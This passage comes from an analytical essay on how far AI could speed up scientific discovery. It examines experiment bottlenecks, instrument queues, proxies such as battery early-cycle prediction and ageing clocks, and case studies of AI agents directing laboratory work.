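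Most of the discoveries on the list needed sequencing or microscopy, and the list leaves out supporting inventions, such as the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. But optogenetics, CAR-T, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines did not depend on one another. Better-staffed laboratories could arguably have pursued all four at once by about 2000, when sequencing was common, though they probably could not have pursued any of them in 1977, when Frederick Sanger published the method that made sequencing practical. Amodei's claim therefore holds fairly well within a generation of discoveries but not across generations.

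This may be enough for Amodei's forecast. At about one major discovery a year, a century brings about 100, and he thinks clever enough researchers could already make hundreds. If 100 of those are within reach of today's tools, AI could make them in ten years without any long chains. But they might not be worth as much as the 100 that a normal century would bring. Biologists in 1977 must also have had many discoveries within reach, but gene editing with CRISPR was not one of them.

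Past chains of discoveries give a rough check. Sanger's 1977 DNA sequencing method led to the first complete genome of a free-living bacterium in 1995, to CRISPR editing in 2012, and to the first approved CRISPR treatment in 2023. That is three steps in 46 years, or between six and seven in a century. At that rate, fitting a century of progress into ten years would leave about 18 months per step, and fitting in 1,000 years would leave about eight weeks, too short for most experiments on mice.

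Eighteen months could be enough to develop a new laboratory tool if AI had removed most of the delays in thinking and organisation. It would not have been enough for the CRISPR treatment, which took more than four years to get from its first patient to approval. One chain of discoveries is weak evidence, and scientists can sometimes work around a missing step. Before CRISPR, for example, biologists edited genes with custom-made proteins called zinc-finger nucleases. Still, the dates suggest that a tenfold speed-up is more plausible for tools than for cures.

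### What 900 times more thinking would buy

AI companies can increase their thinking more easily than their experiments, which makes them a useful test of how far parallel work helps. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments would keep growing only at its recent rate. The copies would run on separate computers.

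The five estimated how quickly AI would then improve:

| Researcher | Progress at the recent pace, and how long it would take with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 times, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in under 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
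| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 times, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. They disagreed about how much the copies could gain by choosing and designing experiments better. Some thought competent researchers already do this nearly as well as possible, while others expected very large gains. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time, as Amodei does, while researcher 4 expected it to shrink.

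These guesses are far below what the standard equation would predict if only labour limited research. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.4. At that value, 900 times the labour would at first make progress almost 14,000 times as fast. They don't make that prediction, and they leave computing power out of the equation for simplicity. But the gap between 14,000 and 20 shows how much depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder.

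Economic data haven't settled whether research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In their basic model it can, but when they accounted for how large the most advanced AI models have become, labour and computing power were complements, like Amodei's pilots and planes.

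Extra researchers can also slow one another down. One of the five compared the copies to a software company in which "this whole pace of development actually slows down the more engineers you add". *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this problem to Brooks's law, a rule of software management. The number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents make almost half a million. Better organisation can make most of those conversations unnecessary, and one researcher thought AI copies could coordinate much better than people.

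Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect AI to advance quickly. It interviewed them in March 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now. Real companies are still a long way from the scenario. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, but OpenAI had also added computing power, which may partly explain the increase.

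### Rationing the laboratory

One of the five researchers thought physical research would have a bigger problem than AI research, because work on robots, proteins and fusion reactors needs real-world measurements, which would arrive very slowly compared with the copies' thinking. The researcher suggested that the copies should spend their effort on designing laboratories that give faster feedback. These might look very different from laboratories built for people.

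Until they exist, agents have to share the instruments, samples and technicians already available. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that without better ways to manage the demand, "automated ideation will merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". AI can predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but somebody still has to make and examine the promising ones.

A backlog adds to the latency of every experiment in it. If jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait for an instrument is

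length of a run × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the instrument is busy. If a run takes two hours and the instrument is busy half the time, the average wait is two hours. At 90% it is 18 hours, and at 99% it is more than eight days. A manager who keeps an expensive microscope almost fully booked gets the most measurements per dollar, but a project that needs ten rounds could spend nearly three months in the queue. A good booking system would reduce these waits. Even so, research that depends on quick rounds needs instruments that are sometimes idle.

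More capacity would help, and Tomašev and colleagues expect much of it to come from contract research companies and automated laboratories that AI agents can use like an online service. OpenAI has already connected a model to a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. This works best when experiments use standard samples and procedures. DeBardeleben says it helps less in fields that depend on fieldwork, unique observations or very large facilities.

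Some experimental capacity is hard to add even with more money. Clinical trials are short of volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to worsen the shortage by designing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, which leaves fewer people eligible for each trial. Researchers also have only one planet on which to test a climate intervention. They can plant a drought-resistant crop in many climates at once, but each round of testing still lasts a growing season.

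Tomašev and colleagues propose rationing physical tests in stages. Agents would check an idea on a computer first, then in a small study, and run a full-scale experiment only if the earlier results justified it. People and AI agents would also trade laboratory time and data in a market. Companies would get paid for sharing the results of failed experiments, so that other agents didn't repeat them. A market could direct instruments to the most valuable work, but it could also favour whoever has the most money. The group accepts that prices can't reflect every kind of value and that research for the public good would need separate support.

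DeBardeleben would have facilities allocate instrument time by explicit rules. An agent requesting time would have to state which uncertainty the measurement would reduce and how each possible result would change the project. A scheduler would then compare the requests. Both schemes are proposals, and both depend on agents estimating the value of an experiment before it is run. That is difficult even for experts, and copies of one model may all misjudge an experiment's value in the same way. DeBardeleben therefore wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could disprove the assumptions behind the rest of the programme.

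## Experiments designed to finish sooner

A laboratory can also save time by changing the experiments themselves. It can run fewer experiments by choosing ones that reveal more or by combining many tests in one sample. It can use heat or another stress to make a slow failure happen sooner, or stop an experiment early and predict how it would have ended. Early prediction can save the most time, but only if somebody has already run similar experiments to the end.

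### Choosing tests that reveal more

DeBardeleben's scheduler would need an estimate of what a measurement is worth before anyone makes it. One standard estimate, the expected information gain, starts from the researcher's uncertainty, measured in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability she gives to answer i. If a million answers are equally likely, H is about 20 bits. The expected information gain is H before the experiment minus the average H after it, weighted by the probability of each result.

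A yes-or-no test that never gives a wrong answer yields an average of 1 bit of information if yes and no are equally likely. If the researcher is already 95% sure of a yes, the average falls to 0.29 bits, because a no would give her 4.3 bits but comes only once in 20 tests. Singling out one option in a million therefore takes about 20 tests with even odds, or about 70 with odds of 95 to 5. If the test is wrong one time in ten, it yields at most 0.53 bits, so she would need at least about 38 tests.

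Even a superintelligence gets at most 1 bit on average from a yes-or-no result, as Yudkowsky accepts, and this limits how many tests it can save by choosing them better. An experimenter whose tests each have a 70% chance of one result and a 30% chance of the other gets an average of 0.88 bits per test and needs about 23 tests. Perfect choices would reduce that to about 20. The AI researchers who told Forethought that there was little left to gain from better choices may be right about simple searches like this.

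Intelligence can also reduce the number of tests in other ways. If a researcher knows enough to cut a million options to a thousand before she starts, she saves ten tests that would each have halved the options. She can also choose measurements that give more information. A measurement with 16 equally likely results can yield 4 bits, whereas the yeast biologist gets at most 1 bit per well if she records only whether it is cloudy or clear. If she also measures the sodium inside the cells, she may learn why a strain died, which might let her choose the next two changes together.

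When tests differ in length, the information gained per day matters more than the information gained per test. Gaining 20 bits from tests run one after another takes 600 days if each test yields 1 bit and lasts 30 days, but only about 70 days if each yields 0.29 bits and lasts one day.

Researchers rarely know the probabilities, so they estimate them with a statistical model. *Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction* (Vu, 2025) describes a system at Berkeley Lab that picks the battery tests whose results its model predicts with the least certainty. This usually works, but a broken instrument also gives unpredictable results, and researchers learn nothing from them.

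An article by Dailing for the University of Chicago describes a model that searched a million possible electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge inside a battery, starting with only 58 measurements. The team tested the model's suggestions, fed the results back and found four new solvents that rival the best electrolytes in use. A small number of measurements was enough partly because similar molecules behave alike, so each result helps predict how many other candidates will perform. Finding four good solvents is also much easier than finding the single best one in a million.

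### Many tests in one sample

If about 1% of people carry a virus, testing one person yields only about 0.1 bits of information, because the result is nearly always negative. In 2020 Israeli researchers got more out of each COVID test by mixing samples. They divided samples from 384 people among 48 pools, with each person's sample in six pools and 48 people's samples in each pool. With five carriers, slightly under half the pools test positive, which is close to the even odds at which a test is most informative. A program then finds the set of carriers that best explains the results. The researchers later screened 1,115 healthcare workers with 144 tests.

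The method can identify up to five carriers among the 384 people. There are about 69 billion possible sets of five or fewer, and identifying the right one takes 36 bits of information. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit, so no scheme using such tests could guarantee an answer with fewer than 36. The researchers used 48, so even a superhuman designer could have saved at most 12. Pooling also depends on carriers being rare. If a fifth of the people were infected, almost every pool would test positive and the results would be useless.

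Yeast biologists can pool many experiments in one flask. They give each strain its own short DNA sequence as a barcode, grow thousands of strains together in salty broth, and count the barcodes before and after. The strains whose barcodes become more common cope best with salt. One flask replaces dozens of 96-well plates, though a strain that leaks something protective can distort the results by helping its neighbours. Like extra plates, pooling raises throughput without making the yeast grow any faster.

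### Making things age faster

Heat speeds up most chemical reactions, so engineers test how long a product will last by keeping it hot. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration:

Acceleration = exp[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. If Eₐ is 0.7 eV, a value engineers often assume for electronics, raising the temperature from 25 to 85 °C speeds up ageing about 96 times, so ten years of wear take 38 days.

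The answer depends heavily on Eₐ. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the acceleration is only 26 times, and the 38-day test covers less than three years. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, estimated 0.12 eV for the growth of a film that forms inside lithium-ion batteries. At that value, the acceleration is only about two times. Engineers usually have to find the right value by testing at several temperatures and seeing how the rate changes.

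The formula also works only if the same process causes failure in the test and in normal use. Fast charging can damage a battery by depositing lithium as metal on its negative electrode, and Attia and colleagues note that warmth makes this less likely. A battery could therefore pass a hot test but fail in winter. Similarly, engineers overestimated the long-term strength of some chromium steels for power stations because the metal's structure changed over the years in ways that shorter, hotter tests hadn't revealed.

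Biologists can get results from animal experiments sooner by raising the dose, but a high dose may cause harm through a process that does not happen in people. In the 1970s, rats that ate very large amounts of the sweetener saccharin developed bladder tumours. Later research traced the tumours to deposits that form in rat urine at such doses but not in human urine, and in 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

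### A battery's life from its first hundred cycles

A proxy measure predicts the outcome of a slow process from an early reading, without speeding up the process itself. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, tried this with 124 lithium-ion batteries of the same commercial model. They fast-charged the batteries in 72 different ways and counted how many cycles of charging and discharging each went through before it could hold only 80% of its rated charge. Some batteries lasted about 150 cycles and others 2,300.

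Lost capacity, the obvious early sign, was nearly useless for predicting how long a battery would last. After 100 cycles, 81% of the batteries held slightly more charge than at the start. Capacity at that point had a correlation of only 0.27 with the logarithm of lifespan.

Severson and colleagues found a better predictor in the voltage. They recorded how much charge each battery delivered at each voltage in cycle 10 and again in cycle 100, subtracted one curve from the other, and calculated the variance of the difference. On logarithmic scales, this variance had a correlation of −0.93 with lifespan. They think it reflects damage to the negative electrode. The electrode starts with spare room for lithium, so early damage shifts the voltage without reducing capacity. Once the spare room is gone, lithium builds up as metal and capacity falls quickly.

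The group fitted its models to 41 batteries run to failure, then tested them on the others. According to the published abstract of *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, the best models predicted lifespan from the first 100 cycles with an error of 9.1%, and could sort batteries into two lifespan groups after five cycles with an error of 4.9%. The accepted manuscript has slightly different figures for its fullest model, 7.5% on one test set and 10.7% on another. The 7.5% excludes one battery that failed quickly and matched none of the usual patterns; including it raises the error to 14.1%. Guessing the average lifespan every time would have given an error of 30% or more.

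### Sixteen days instead of 560

Attia and colleagues then used early prediction to look for a way to charge the same model of battery to 80% in ten minutes without wearing it out. They had 224 candidate protocols, which differed in how much current they supplied at each stage. Running a battery to failure took about 40 days, and their machine could test 48 at once. Testing every protocol three times would have taken 14 batches, or 560 days. Instead they stopped each test after 100 cycles, about four days, and predicted the battery's lifespan, which let them finish in four batches.

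A program chose the first 48 protocols at random. After each batch it estimated a lifespan μ and an uncertainty σ for all 224, on the assumption that similar protocols give similar lifespans. It then chose the 48 protocols with the highest values of

μ + βσ

and halved β for each new batch. Suppose one protocol has an estimated lifespan of 1,000 cycles with an uncertainty of 50, and another has 850 with an uncertainty of 150. When β is 2.5, they score 1,125 and 1,225, so the program prefers the one it knows less about. When β has fallen to 0.625, they score 1,031 and 944, and it prefers the one that already looks good.

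Simple arithmetic separates the savings from prediction and from adaptive choice. Only the last plan in this table is one the group carried out:

| Plan | Days per batch | Batches | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every protocol three times, run to failure | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Adaptive choice, run to failure | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Every protocol three times, early prediction | 4 | 14 | 56 |
| Every protocol once, early prediction | 4 | 5 | 20 |
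| Adaptive choice, early prediction | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Prediction cut the length of each batch by a factor of ten, and adaptive choice cut the number of batches by a factor of 3.5. But the second figure is relative to testing every protocol three times. Compared with testing each one once, adaptive choice saved only four days, though it also let the group skip 117 protocols and repeat the promising ones.

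A smaller comparison on nine protocols also suggests that most of the time savings came from prediction. Random search with full-length tests needed about 7,700 hours of battery testing to match what the complete system achieved in 500. With small testing budgets, random search did about as well as adaptive choice. In the group's simulations, adaptive choice helped most when the laboratory could test few batteries at once.

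To check the system's rankings, Attia and colleagues ran five batteries to failure on each of the nine protocols. The rankings matched the measured lifetimes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. The system's top three protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for four protocols based on earlier designs. But a protocol it had ranked 99th lasted 880 cycles, so it was better at avoiding bad protocols than at picking the best. Unexpectedly, the top three kept the current nearly constant, while most published designs reduce it step by step.

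The 16 days don't include the time to run the 41 training batteries to failure, because the group already had those results. At about an hour per cycle, a battery that lasts 2,300 cycles takes roughly three months to fail. A laboratory without those results might need up to 110 days for its first search, and 16 for the next one with the same kind of battery.

### Batteries unlike the old ones

Later researchers have tried to avoid running new batteries to failure. In *Feature-Driven Closed-Loop Optimization for Battery Fast Charging Design with Machine Learning*, Zhang, Han and Xiong (2023) looked for charging strategies that improved an early sign of lifespan, so they didn't have to build a predictor. But somebody first had to run batteries to failure to learn that the sign was a good indicator of lifespan.

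Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, 2025) used data from past battery tests to predict how long new designs would last. They trained their system only on public data from small cylindrical batteries, then tested it on 123 large, flat ones of eight types. A physical model converted data from each battery's first 50 cycles into quantities that mean the same thing in both kinds of battery, such as how fast lithium moves through each electrode. The predictions were off by 7.2% on average. Under assumptions the researchers call conservative, the evaluation would take 33 days instead of 1,333.

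Their system still requires engineers to build some prototypes and test them for tens of cycles, according to the University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days data* (2026). In the study, the researchers tested 51% of the batteries this way. The system predicted the cycle life of the rest only from how they would be charged and used, so those predictions can't show how a wholly new material would age. TechSpot reports that the battery maker Farasis funded the work and supplied the cells, which makes the test more representative of industry but also gives the company an interest in the result.

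The largest dataset so far is still small. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), published in a journal in September 2026, describes a model built on data from 977 batteries under 532 ageing conditions, 418 of which were tested on only one battery each. The model received extra training on a few batteries of each new kind, which had to be run to the end of their lives. Its predictions were then on average 24.8% better than those of its strongest rival, and it worked for sodium-ion and zinc-ion batteries as well as lithium-ion ones.

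Studies differ on how accurate such models are for unfamiliar batteries. *Universal Battery Degradation Forecasting Driven by Foundation Model Across Diverse Chemistries* (2026) reports stable accuracy on chemistries left out of the training data. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), however, every method made larger errors on a test battery that lost a tenth of its capacity in 100 cycles. The fastest-ageing battery in the training data had taken 214 cycles to lose that much. Both results can be right, because batteries with a new chemistry may age much like those in the training data, while one with a familiar chemistry may age at a rate the data doesn't cover.

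### When the early sign misleads

Researchers have to calibrate a proxy before they can rely on it, by comparing early readings with slow outcomes in cases where both are known. The calibration may not hold for other kinds of cases. In the check on nine protocols, the early predictions averaged 145 cycles too high. Attia and colleagues attribute the error to these batteries having been stored longer than the training batteries. The ranking still held because the error was similar for every protocol.

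A proxy can be especially misleading when it is used to judge a new treatment. Heart attack patients who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. When an American trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo. The drugs improved the proxy, the number of extra beats, but also caused fatal heart rhythms. A proxy is safe for judging a treatment only if it captures all the treatment's important effects on the outcome, and researchers usually have to wait for the outcome to find out whether it does.

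### Ageing clocks

A good proxy would be especially useful in research on human ageing, where the outcome takes decades. As people age, chemical tags called methyl groups appear at some places on their DNA and disappear from others. In 2013 Steve Horvath, at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a formula, known as an ageing clock, that estimates a person's age from the methyl groups at 353 of these places, typically to within about four years. Researchers might learn in a year or two whether a drug slows ageing by checking whether it lowers the reading of such a clock.

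Horvath calibrated his clock on age in years, so a perfect version would give the same reading for a healthy 60-year-old and a dying one. Later clocks have better targets. GrimAge (2019) uses records of when people died, and DunedinPACE (2022) uses 20 years of measurements of how fast a group of New Zealanders declined. Both help predict illness and death among people ageing in the ordinary way.

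Epigenetic clocks are less well tested as measures of whether a treatment works. In a two-year American trial, 220 healthy adults either ate as usual or tried to cut their calories by a quarter, and the dieters managed about 12%. Researchers led from Columbia University reported in 2023 that the diet had lowered the DunedinPACE reading by 2–3% but had no significant effect on GrimAge. Nobody knows which clock is right, because nobody has followed the participants long enough to see whether the dieters live longer.

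In mice, researchers can check whether an ageing clock's readings match a treatment's effect on lifespan. Eating less and taking rapamycin both lengthen mouse lives and slow the changes that mouse clocks measure. The National Institute on Aging's programme has also tested many drugs that had no effect on lifespan, which are just as useful for calibration because a good clock should not respond to them. Each new comparison takes about three years, but it could save much more time later if the clock then worked for similar drugs.

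Treatments that act on the tags themselves are the hardest to judge by a clock reading. Turning an adult cell back into a stem cell, known as reprogramming, resets Horvath's clock to about zero, and several companies hope that partial reprogramming will rejuvenate old tissue. But full reprogramming causes tumours in mice. Because these treatments are designed to change the tags, a younger reading shows that the tags have changed but is poor evidence that the animal will live longer.

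Better analysis could reduce some of the waiting in human trials. Some long medical trials stored participants' blood and recorded who later died. Where enough samples survive, an AI could help check whether treatments that prevented deaths had also lowered the clock readings early on. None of those trials tested reprogramming, though, so the first reprogramming treatment would still need a trial long enough to show whether it prevents illness or death.

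## What AI agents have done in laboratories

AI agents have chosen or directed real experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. Robots handled the samples in some projects and people did in others. Few published accounts record how long each step took. Where the times are known, the biological and chemical processes themselves took up only a small share of the total, partly because researchers have mostly given agents experiments that finish within hours or days.

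### Six rounds in six months

The best-documented case is a project that OpenAI ran with Ginkgo Bioworks. People from both companies chose the goal, which was to make proteins more cheaply in a cell-free system. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, designed the mixtures. Ginkgo's robots in Boston combined the ingredients, kept the plates warm and measured the protein made in each well. The test protein glows green, so it was easy to measure. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. GPT-5 then received the measurements, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next batch.

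*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a cost of $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous record of $698. The yield was 3.04 grams per litre, 27% above that of the previous record recipe. The project tested 36,000 mixtures, about 29,500 of them in the six main rounds.

| Round | Plates | What people did before or during the round |
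|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Changed several stock solutions that the robots were dispensing unevenly |
| 2 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Bought some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the DNA and the cell extract; gave GPT-5 a computer, the internet, fuller data and the record-holders' paper |
| 5 | 62 | Kept roughly the same set-up |
| 6 | 128 | Had GPT-5's reasoning graded against a checklist written by experts |

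The first three rounds took about 40 days each, and the last three took about 20 days each. The mixtures usually spent 20 hours in the incubator, though some plates needed only six hours in a machine that shook them while keeping them warm. If all the plates in a round had gone in together for 20 hours, the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation, less than 3% of the half year they took.

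Smith and colleagues don't say what took up the rest of the time, but they describe several tasks and delays that could have. Staff grew bacteria in fermenters to make the extract, and an outside company produced the DNA. People mixed the stock solutions and loaded and unloaded the robots. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. The project averaged about three plates a day.

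The Vienna group's formula implies that a 182-day project with five days of waiting could in principle run 36 times faster. GPT-5 was already doing most of the experimental design, so most of that gain would have to come from better preparation and more machines.

### Who lowered the cost

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after people had changed the materials, the tools and the information all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The paper they gave GPT-5 came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, which held the record they were trying to beat. Jewett told *Nature* that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own, as quoted in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). He also told *Scientific American* that the result was "a pretty big deal".

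GPT-5 had some of the right ideas before it saw Jewett's paper. It suggested replacing the building blocks of RNA, which are expensive, with cheaper precursors, a swap that was central to Jewett's record. Only two of the 480 plates it designed were badly flawed. In one of them, every well contained only two sugars because of an error in converting units.

A litre of the new mixture cost about $1,283, 23% less than the $1,676 for a litre of Jewett's. It also yielded 27% more protein, and each change accounts for roughly half of the saving per gram. Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and less DNA, but Ginkgo's staff had set those reduced amounts in the robots' standard procedure, which used them in every well. GPT-5's contribution was to find recipes that made more protein from less extract.

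The record also depended on manual work. Robots screened the mixtures in tiny wells, but people tested the best ones in larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the liquid. The figures of $422 and 3.04 grams come from those tubes. In the wells, the cheapest recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for Jewett's.

All the optimisation used a single green protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, six came out in amounts large enough to see with a standard stain, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the improvement extends to other proteins and cell-free systems.

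The project also supplies a little evidence on whether AI can judge an experiment before anyone runs it, which it would have to do to ration laboratory time. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring. The number of mixtures tested may have mattered more, as the six rounds covered about 24 times as many as Jewett's group had needed to set the old record. Smith and colleagues, who all work or have worked for the two companies, believe they could not have reached that scale without an AI-driven laboratory, but they did not compare GPT-5 with people or other software using the same robots.

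### A month on one reaction

People gave GPT-5 its research question. In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one, a company with a robotic chemistry laboratory, tried leaving more of the choice of what to research to AI. They combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry system, and asked for a valuable new reagent that would allow new reactions in a single container. The AI proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two building blocks common in drugs would join directly. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese account based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the dates.

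| Dates in 2026 | Work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 October | Choosing the idea and writing a detailed plan | Gemini and Maria |
| 12 October | Laying out 384 experiments, in 30 minutes | Maria; chemists then adjusted the plan |
| 14–20 October | Running the experiments and analysing the data | Robots and Maria |
| 20 October–1 November | Finding out what had gone wrong, checking by hand and running two more rounds | Chemists, Gemini, Maria and robots |

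Almost every experiment in the first round failed. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other. Neither they nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. One experiment without the two ingredients worked, which suggested what to try next. After Gemini and Maria replaced one of the two ingredients, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, and then six of the last seven.

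Nearly all of the 384 experiments shared the same mistake, so running them at once gave little protection against it. A chemist who had tried three or four by hand might have found the problem within days, but a smaller batch might not have included the one experiment that worked. The project needed three automated rounds, and the first took six days from the robots' start to the end of the analysis. The AI took three days to produce its first plan, so even instant planning would have shortened the month-long project by only about a tenth. A model that identified the two ingredients as incompatible beforehand could have saved most of a round.

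The chemists also found that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited. They think the methods still need refining, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. Their preprint describes one reaction, and other laboratories will have to find out how useful it is.

In an earlier project with OpenAI, announced in June, Molecule.one used Maria with the model GPT-5.4. Scientists wrote the prompts, and GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to a copper reaction that drug chemists often struggle with. People approved the experiments after small corrections, and Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got higher yields in 11. That check matters because reactions can behave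 differently in very small volumes than in the volumes chemists normally use.

A laboratory can also run an experiment correctly but misread the result. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, using predictions from Google DeepMind, spent 17 days mixing powders, heating them in furnaces and identifying the products from X-ray patterns. Researchers had chosen the target materials, and IT之家 reports that the laboratory succeeded with 36 of 57. But chemists who reanalysed the data in 2024 argued that it had made no new materials, mainly because its software had mistaken known, disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. The furnaces largely determined how fast the laboratory could work, but faster furnaces would not have made the identifications more accurate.

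Experiments on living cells involve more waiting that cannot be shortened. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system to test ideas about brewer's yeast. It combined about 60,000 known facts about yeast with new measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses, and people picked the ones involving five amino acids. A language model then helped design the experiments and translated them into instructions for robots, which moved the liquids, grew the yeast and took samples. People still did some of the physical work, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. One finding was that the compound aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

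### Agents that plan and people who pipette

In several other well-known projects, the agents did only the thinking. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of parasitic DNA get into many different species of bacteria. His group had spent years finding the answer but had not yet published it. Within two days, the system's top suggestion was the group's answer, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to enter different bacteria.

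Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the several years Penadés's group took is misleading, because the group spent much of that time on experiments and the co-scientist did none. The group had given it their 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published "but in different bits". The system connected known findings, as Don Swanson did in his work on fish oil. The group had already tested the answer, and their full study appeared in *Cell* in September 2025. If they had asked the co-scientist at the start, they might have tried the right experiment much earlier, but they would still have had to run it.

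Gary Peltz at Stanford asked the co-scientist for drugs that might reverse liver scarring, and his laboratory then tested the suggestions on small pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Drugs from two of the three suggested classes reduced the scarring, but the two drugs Peltz had picked himself did not. Five drugs are too few to show that the AI's choices are better than Peltz's. The test also doesn't show whether the drugs help patients, whose livers scar over years.

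The Virtual Lab, built at Stanford, imitates a research group. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Kyle Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked it to design small antibody fragments that would bind to recent variants of the COVID virus. One agent acted as head of the laboratory and met with others that acted as specialists and a critic. The agents decided to modify four known fragments and combined several existing protein-design programs to do it. People contributed only about 1% of the words in the discussions.

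The design work took days. Scientists then made 92 of the fragments in bacteria and tested them. Over 90% could be produced in soluble form, and two bound to a recent variant while still binding well to the original virus. The published tests measured only binding, so they do not show whether either fragment would stop an infection. Finding out would take further rounds of tests with live virus, and then with animals.

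FutureHouse's system Robin covered more of the research loop. People asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, suggested drugs to test and chose an experiment to measure their effect. People did the laboratory work and returned the results. Robin analysed the data, proposed an experiment to learn how the best drug worked and suggested more drugs. The strongest candidate was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

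FutureHouse said the Robin project took about two and a half months from the original idea to the submitted paper. It could move that fast because cells in a dish respond within days. The experiments measured how much debris the cells cleared, which is a proxy for protecting sight. Trials of recent drugs for the advanced form of the disease followed patients for at least a year before measuring the main result, so one such trial would take several times as long as the Robin project. The idea was also less surprising than it first sounded, because other scientists had already tested related drugs on the same kind of cell.

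Anthropic's Claude has designed small proteins meant to bind to disease-related targets, and two outside laboratories have tested them. According to company figures reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the designs succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, with a hit rate of 22 to 35%, compared with a typical 10 to 15%.

If each design succeeds independently, a laboratory with a 12% hit rate has to test 24 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, while a laboratory with a 28% hit rate has to test ten. Either batch fits on one plate, so the better designs save money but no time in that round. They save time when the first batch would otherwise have had no working protein, or when tests are too expensive to run in parallel.

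### An enzyme system found in a database

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports the company's estimate that an expert would have needed weeks or months. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for the enzyme sits next to a gene for an unknown protein and a long row of repeated DNA. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

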